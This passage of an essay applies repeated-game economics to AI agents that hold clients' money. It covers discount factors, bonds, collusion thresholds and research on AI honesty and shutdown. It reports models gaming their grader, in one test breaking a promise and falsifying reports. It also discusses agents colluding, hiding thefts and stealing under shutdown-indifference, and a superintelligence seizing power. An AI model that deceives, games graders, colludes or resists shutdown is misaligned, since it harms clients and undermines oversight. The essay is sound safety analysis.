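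A similar problem arises when the agent holds the client's 400 to pay her bills. Suppose having the bills paid is worth w more to her than the 400 they cost. Client and agent together gain w if all agents pay the bills, and nothing if all agents take the money, because the client then loses what the agent gains. An agent with the half-and-half objective, which assumes that clients will hire it, compares 50 + w with 400. It steals unless w is above 350, and few people would pay that much to avoid paying their own bills. A client is better off with an agent that keeps agreements than with one that considers what would happen if everybody cheated.

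### The character that developers describe

Developers also train models towards a character they describe in writing. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should hold standards of honesty well above many ordinary human ones, not tell even white lies, and behave the same whether or not anyone is observing it. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also says that by default models should not mislead users.

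One of Anthropic's reasons for Claude to be honest is that Claude deals with so many people that it is in an unusually repeated game, where a lie that seems harmless locally could later damage trust in Claude. This is a reputational argument, so it gives an agent with δ = 0 no reason to be honest. Anthropic's constitution also treats honesty as a central part of good character, and that reason doesn't depend on later consequences. A developer who wants honesty to survive myopic training would be wise to base it on this second kind of reason.

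Clients can learn from such a document what the developer was aiming for, but not whether training achieved it. A model's good behaviour in tests may not settle that question either.

### Honesty aimed at a grader

A model that keeps its promises during training may value keeping promises, or it may have learned that its *grader*, the process that scores its behaviour, rewards keeping them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behaviour. In one case, a user asked a model for a random odd number. The model noticed stray data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

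Telling a model what its grader wants is an unreliable test, because the model may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. According to the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed the preferences. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 points, and one that always followed the leadership would have −100.

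Setting the grader against another authority matters because, if the documents mentioned only the grader's preference, a model might adopt the style because it assumed users liked it too, or just because it had read a lot about it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise during the run. Gaps between authorities other than the grader, such as users and the leadership, stayed comparatively flat and close to zero.

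In one honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned from its documents that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while the leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The two copies behaved much alike early in the training run, but late in the run, whether the model kept its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

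The measurement seems to track a real property of the models. On one coding style, the average gap was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring, against 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership, and the method correctly identified whom each was trying to please on a set of short programming tasks.

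These results are weak evidence about the models that OpenAI releases, which go through safety training that these versions lacked. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The results do show that promise-keeping in tests can come to depend on the grader, and that ordinary training can increase this dependence. Xu and Hubinger had thought an agent was unlikely to develop the goal of doing well in training, because this goal seemed more complicated than most objectives that developers train for. A growing grader gap makes goals of roughly that sort seem less implausible.

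The risk to a client begins when the agent's work is no longer graded. If the agent is averse to breaking agreements, the full aversion h applies in every job, graded or not. If it is averse only to a grader's disapproval, the aversion shrinks as a grader becomes less likely to be watching, just as the expected penalty from an overseer shrinks when she checks only some jobs.

More training on the same cases may not help. If developers punish broken promises, a reward-seeking model learns that graders dislike them, and it will behave like an honest model wherever it expects grading. This also makes a myopic agent's good record weaker evidence of honesty, since an agent that left a client's money alone last month may have done so because it suspected it was being graded.

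A developer, or an auditor with enough access, could use the belief test to certify an agent by reporting how much its promise-keeping changes with its beliefs about grading. A client would have good reason to trust an agent whose honesty hardly changed. She can't run the test herself, because it requires retraining copies of the model. She would also need assurance that the agent she hires is the certified version. An owner who wanted an agent that steals could start from a model that cooperated 98% of the time and, judging by the selfish version of GPT-4o, might need only 400 training examples to change it.

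## How long a horizon should be

Bonds, contracts and trained dispositions can keep an agent honest whatever its horizon, so a developer who can use them is free to choose the horizon for other reasons. A developer who relies on reputation needs an agent that cares about later jobs, but such an agent may also deceive people now for a later gain or collude with other agents.

The table compares three horizons. An agent with a horizon of one step cares only about its current action, such as a single payment. An agent with a horizon of one task cares about everything up to the end of that task, and an agent with a longer horizon also cares about later tasks. The table assumes that training has produced the horizon the developer intended.

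| Does the agent have a reason to... | One step | One task | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| deceive now for a later gain? | No | Only if the gain comes before the task ends | Yes, including deceiving its developers in order to reach deployment |
| collude with other agents? | Only for an immediate return | If it meets the same agents often enough during the task | If it is patient enough |
| protect its reputation? | No | Only with people who can react before the task ends | If it is patient enough |
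| respond to promised payment? | Only if the payment comes with that step | Only if the payment comes before the task ends | If it trusts the promise |

The middle column depends on how long the task lasts. An agent that pays one bill has little time to plan anything. But keeping a client's accounts for a year is also a single task, and an agent doing it has a reason to hide a loss in March if the client would otherwise dismiss the agent in April. As owners give agents longer jobs, a horizon of one task becomes more like a horizon of many tasks.

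Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, raise a similar difficulty about shutdown timers, which would make an agent prefer to shut down after a set time. They say there may be no duration that is both long enough for the agent to be capable and short enough for it to be safe.

### Collusion needs patience too

Suppose ten bill-paying agents compete for the same clients. If they all agree to charge more, they collect an extra 100 between them in each period, or 10 each. An agent that breaks the agreement by charging slightly less than the others takes almost all of the 100, which is almost 90 more than its share. The others then go back to competing, and the agent that broke the agreement loses its 10 in every later period.

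Let d be the one-time gain from betraying one's partners and s the surplus per period from colluding. Keeping to the agreement pays when

δs/(1−δ) ≥ d,

which is the same as

δ ≥ d/(d+s).

With d = 90 and s = 10, the threshold is 0.90. The honesty threshold of 0.875 comes from the same formula, with the one-shot gain of 350 as d and the fee of 50 as s. Colluders, like honest traders, have to believe that their partners value future dealings more than a single large gain.

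So reputation can keep the agent honest, without also making collusion worthwhile, only if δ is at least 0.875 and below 0.90. Collusion above 0.90 is possible but not certain, because the agents still have to find each other and settle on a price. The window moves when the market changes:

| Change | Honesty possible from δ = | Collusion possible from δ = |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.875 | 0.90 |
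| Twenty competing agents | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| Eight competing agents | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Fee of 100 instead of 50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Clients notice only half of thefts | 0.933 | 0.90 |
| Colluders notice only half of betrayals | 0.875 | 0.947 |
| Bond of 150 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Bond of 350 | 0 | 0.90 |

With n agents sharing the extra 100 equally, the collusion threshold is (n−1)/n. More competitors widen the window, and with eight or fewer there is no window. The window also closes if clients are bad at noticing theft.

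Better records help both clients and colluders. If each group notices only half of what it needs to see, the thresholds are 0.933 for honesty and 0.947 for price-fixing. If each notices everything, they fall to 0.875 and 0.90. A public register of every job and its price would therefore make both honesty and price-fixing possible for less patient agents. A marketplace operator might do better to publish complaints and keep individual prices private.

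Whether an agent is inside the window also depends on how often the agents can change their prices. An agent that does one job a day and has a daily discount factor of 0.89 is inside it. If the ten agents can change their prices twice a day, the agent's discount factor from one price to the next rises to about 0.94, while the gains from colluding and from betrayal both halve. The threshold stays at 0.90, so this agent can now collude.

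Developers can't aim for so narrow a window, because training doesn't set an agent's internal discount factor to within a few hundredths and the honesty threshold changes from job to job. If the client hands over 800 for the same fee of 50, the threshold is about 0.94 and the window no longer exists. A bond is a better tool because it lowers the honesty threshold without helping the colluders. With a bond of 350 that is settled immediately and that a thief is certain to forfeit, any δ below 0.90 gives honesty without this kind of collusion.

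A very short horizon doesn't rule out every kind of collusion. The contract that produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues works at δ = 0, and sellers could use the same kind of contract to collude against their customers. Each seller could deposit money in a blockchain program that gives it to the others if that seller lowers its price. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but such a program doesn't need a court. Myopia removes collusion that depends on future dealings, but someone still has to watch for collusion enforced by immediate payments.

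### Trading with a superintelligence or being robbed by it

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies similar reasoning to a system that is far more capable than any person and gives no weight to human welfare. The system wants zinc, which people own, and it can buy it or steal it. Thompson works through four situations.

In the first case, a government can punish theft and finds it worthwhile to do so. The system buys the zinc because being punished for theft would leave it worse off than paying. This is a single encounter with no discount factor, so the threat would also work on a myopic system if the punishment arrived within its horizon.

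In the second case, the system is too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to a rival system's territory. The system chooses between stealing everything and skimming, which means taking little enough that people stay. In the third case, people have nowhere to go, and the system chooses between stealing everything and taxing them. People who have lost everything have little reason to produce more, so theft reduces what the system can take later.

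Let S be what the system gets by stealing everything, T the amount it gets by skimming or taxing, and s what it can still take in each period after a theft. In both situations it holds back when

δ(S−s) ≥ S−T.

If S is 400, T is 50 and s is 0, the threshold is 0.875. This is also the bill-paying agent's threshold because the two agents face the same choice, except that the bill-paying agent gives up a client's future fees by stealing, while the other gives up a population's future output.

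In the fourth situation, the system has only one chance to take anything. People protect themselves by producing no more zinc than they need. To get more, the system has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. If buying the zinc is worth 50 to it and using its time elsewhere is worth 40, it pays when its discount factor between payment and delivery is at least 0.8. A less patient system ignores people, because stealing the little they have isn't worth the trouble.

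Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only when people can't impose credible sanctions, they can't leave, and the system is myopic. On this account, a developer who trains a very capable system to be myopic deliberately creates one of the three conditions.

The argument that such a system would be patient is weak. Thompson reasons that digital systems have no natural lifespan, since people can back them up, so most of their existence lies ahead and they will weigh the future heavily. But Pei's effective discount factor depends on both the system's chance of survival and how much it cares about the future. A long life raises only the first. Training may set the second to zero, and a system with δ = 0 would still steal however many backups it had.

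Leaving also protects people less than the conclusion suggests. A myopic system steals everything in the first period, and the people who then flee are better off only because Thompson assumes that the rival takes less, for instance because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If developers had trained all the systems the same way, people would flee from one thief to another. Patient rivals might skim instead, but they might also collude, which, as Thompson notes, would leave people with no exit. If d and s are the same as for the ten bill-paying agents, rivals with δ between 0.875 and 0.90 would skim but could not sustain collusion.

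Patience prevents theft only if human output stays worth more to the system than what it could do with people's resources after taking them. The model assumes this by making s smaller than T. If s rises from 0 to 40, the threshold discount factor rises from 0.875 to 0.972. If s reaches 50, no discount factor below 1 is enough, and above 50 even a perfectly patient system steals.

Thompson defends the assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the system makes zinc better than people do, its attention may be worth more on other tasks, so it gains by leaving the zinc to them. This explains why the system might prefer people's labour to its own, but it doesn't show that their labour is worth more than the land and energy they use, which the system could give to machines.

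A patient system could also invest in doing without people. Suppose it can pay 1,000 once to build machines that bring in 150 a period, starting next period, instead of the 50 it gets in tax. The extra 100 a period covers the cost if δ is at least 0.91. The model leaves out such investments, so it excludes the possibility that more patience makes things worse.

The fourth situation depends on people having nothing worth stealing when the system arrives. They can refuse to produce more zinc, but they already own mines, houses and savings, and a myopic system has no reason to leave those alone. Each producer must also keep output low even though others might be tempted to sell. A fully myopic system never pays in advance, so the best people can achieve by withholding production is to be ignored and live at subsistence level.

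### The patience needed to seize power

Thompson's last three situations begin after the system has become too strong to punish. How it gained that power matters to the case for myopia, because the process would probably take a long time, and each step would require giving something up now for a return much later.

Suppose a scheme yields its prize after 100 jobs. An agent with a discount factor of δ = 0.89 per job values the prize at about 1/115,000 of its full worth, while an agent with δ = 0.99 values it at more than a third. The first agent is just patient enough to treat its clients honestly and is unlikely to pursue a long conspiracy. A large enough prize could still tempt it, but a fully myopic agent would ignore a delayed prize of any size.

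Some theory also supports this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an example by Turner and colleagues (2021) in which an agent can enter one of two rooms, each of which leaves it further choices, or a state where it is permanently shut down. An agent that cares about the long run tends to avoid shutdown, whatever its goals, because it would lose options it might need. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents tend to seek power, at the expense of any others around them, when the discount factor δ is close to 1. An agent with δ = 0 compares only the next states, so losing later options doesn't affect its choice.

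This is a conjecture about ideally rational agents, and it doesn't specify how close to 1 the discount factor has to be. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* adds that the argument leads to catastrophe only if agents come to believe they must completely disempower humanity to prevent shutdown.

The arguments for and against myopia mostly concern different times. Before a system has overwhelming power, myopia removes a reason to work towards it. If the system gets that power anyway, perhaps because people handed it control of something vital, future consequences don't restrain it if it is myopic. A myopic system might also be able to seize power in one action, which requires no patience. For a bill-paying agent that its owner can switch off, the argument for myopia seems much stronger, and a bond can deal with the theft. I would put little trust in either a short or a long horizon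 for a system that nobody could punish.

### Risk-averse agents

Some proposals keep an agent's interest in future payments and try to make that interest safe. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests aiming at the utility function

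u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the discounted value of its future pay, and α sets how much it dislikes risk. The value of u never exceeds 1, however rich the system gets.

Suppose a system with a risk-aversion coefficient of α = 0.01 has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. If it believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it, Forethought calculates that promising about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. If the system discounts at 10% a year, it would accept about 10 cents a day instead. A risk-neutral system would want more than half the universe.

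This system counts future pay as wealth, so it isn't myopic, and its risk aversion changes how strongly reputation constrains it. Suppose the bill-paying agent has δ = 0.9, an honest career is worth 500 to it, and clients notice half of all thefts. Stealing brings 400 if they notice and 850 if they don't, which averages 625, so a risk-neutral agent steals. For a risk-averse agent with α = 0.01, the average utility of stealing is 0.9907 and that of honesty is 0.9933, so it stays honest.

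The result reverses if honesty is the riskier choice. Suppose clients notice every theft, so stealing brings exactly 400, but an honest agent may lose its client for reasons it can't control and earn only the first fee of 50. A risk-neutral agent is honest if it has at least a 78% chance of keeping the client, while an agent with α = 0.01 needs at least a 98% chance. Forethought recognises the general problem and warns that a system with a higher α might steal a nearly certain $10 rather than work for a 51% chance of $394.

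The second case may be more common, because a reputation is usually an uncertain asset and the agent already holds the client's 400. An owner could address this case by guaranteeing the agent's future pay unless someone proves misconduct.

Risk aversion could also discourage collusion, since partners may not keep their word. In Forethought's example, a system that sees a 51% chance of its employer keeping a promise to pay $394 would turn down an outsider's offer of the whole universe if it saw no more than a 50% chance of the outsider delivering. Forethought also suggests paying systems to reveal the signals they use to collude. That payment could be immediate, so it might work on myopic agents too.

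Payment can be delayed, but it must then be larger. If people can judge the work only after five years, the $394 becomes about $633 at a discount rate of 10% a year. Even with the risk-averse function, a myopic agent has no reason to prefer 50 to 400.

Forethought accepts that a risk-averse system would still rebel if it were almost certain of succeeding. Its proposal also depends on risk aversion learned on small gambles carrying over to enormous ones. In early experiments on language models, risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly.

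### Agents indifferent to when they shut down

An agent could also care about the future in general but not about how long it will keep running. This is meant to address the concern in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that many agents plausibly think they can do more good if they keep running, and so would favour preventing shutdown.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*. A trajectory is a possible course of events, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent reliably picks the better of two trajectories of the same length but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, which in practice means that it chooses between them at random.

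Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it couldn't affect its chances of shutdown. Suppose an agent wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it spends its effort on resisting, it makes none now and has a 90% chance of surviving to make two. Resisting gives the higher average, 1.8 paperclips against 1.2. The agent still allows shutdown, because it compares the two options separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if shutdown comes early, and 3 instead of 2 if it comes late.

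The same comparison can lead the agent to steal. In an example that Thornley calls Work or Steal, an agent wants to increase its user's bank balance. Honest work adds $1 and leaves a 99% chance of surviving to add $100 more. Theft adds $2 but leaves only a 1% chance of surviving to do so. On average, work adds $100 and theft adds $3. But theft adds a dollar more than work whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent steals.

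Whether reputation keeps this agent from stealing therefore depends on what happens to it after a theft. Suppose the bill-paying agent would do ten jobs if it never stole, and clients notice every theft.

- If its owner responds by shutting it down, the agent ignores that penalty. Over a run of ten jobs it compares 400 plus nine fees, or 850, with 500 for honest work. Over a run of one job, it compares 400 with 50. It steals in either case.
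- If clients stop hiring it but the owner leaves it running, the length doesn't change. Over ten jobs the agent compares 400 with 500, and it is honest.

Other parts of Thornley's argument support this distinction, though he doesn't draw it himself. He shows that such an agent can make long-term investments and take care to avoid accidents that would disable it, and he suggests that people could deter it from resisting shutdown by refusing to trade with it. Lost business can penalize the agent as long as the loss doesn't take the form of a shutdown signal.

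An owner who shuts down any agent caught stealing would thus remove the deterrent. The owner should instead leave the agent running with no clients or a low spending limit, and keep shutdown for emergencies. The agent also has to expect this, because it would ignore complaints if it expected every one to end in shutdown.

Thornley admits that the recklessness is a drawback, but replies that every method short of full alignment has similar drawbacks and that this agent at least lets people shut it down and retrain it. Retraining could make it dislike illegal acts, which would reverse its choice in Work or Steal. This is a sensible answer for developers, but it relies on a trained disposition and doesn't help the first client who loses 400.

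Because it still has a long horizon, the agent can also still collude, or hide a theft so that clients keep hiring it.

Training for these preferences has worked in simple settings, where agents collect coins on a small grid with a button that delays shutdown. They play the same grid repeatedly, and their reward for coins shrinks each time they choose a run length they have chosen before. They can't remember their earlier choices, so their best strategy is to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

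Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this on grids the agents hadn't seen. Two kinds of small neural network scored about 0.75 out of 1 both for collecting the available coins and for choosing randomly between lengths. The two kinds collected 11% and 18% more of the available coins than similar networks trained in the ordinary way. A language model that chose from a list of actions scored 1.0 for coins and 0.96 for randomness. None of these tests involved clients or stealing, and Cullen and colleagues say larger and more realistic settings are a priority.

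### Contracts and property of their own

Promised payment influences an agent only if the agent expects to receive it and can use it. Forethought mentions several ways to make promises to AI systems credible. One is to give the systems economic rights to make contracts and own property, a proposal it credits to Salib and Goldstein (2024), among others. Less drastic options include honesty policies at AI companies and a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AI systems' reasonable requests.

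These rights would strengthen the reputational incentives of an agent that values the future. Today an agent's fees usually belong to its owner, so the agent cares about them only if training has made it care. If it kept its fees and wanted things that money could buy, it would have a more direct stake in its record. It could also sue a client who didn't pay.

For a myopic agent, the right to be paid next month is worth nothing, and so is the right to sue if the payment doesn't arrive. Property might still help if the agent's objective counted its current balance. The agent's savings could then serve as a bond, so the owner wouldn't have to lock up any money.

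But the agent would have to leave the money in its account until someone had checked the job. A myopic agent free to spend its savings has no reason to keep any for the next job, so the client would need a contract that blocks withdrawals until the work is finished. A patient agent would save without being told to, but it could use its savings to pay accomplices.
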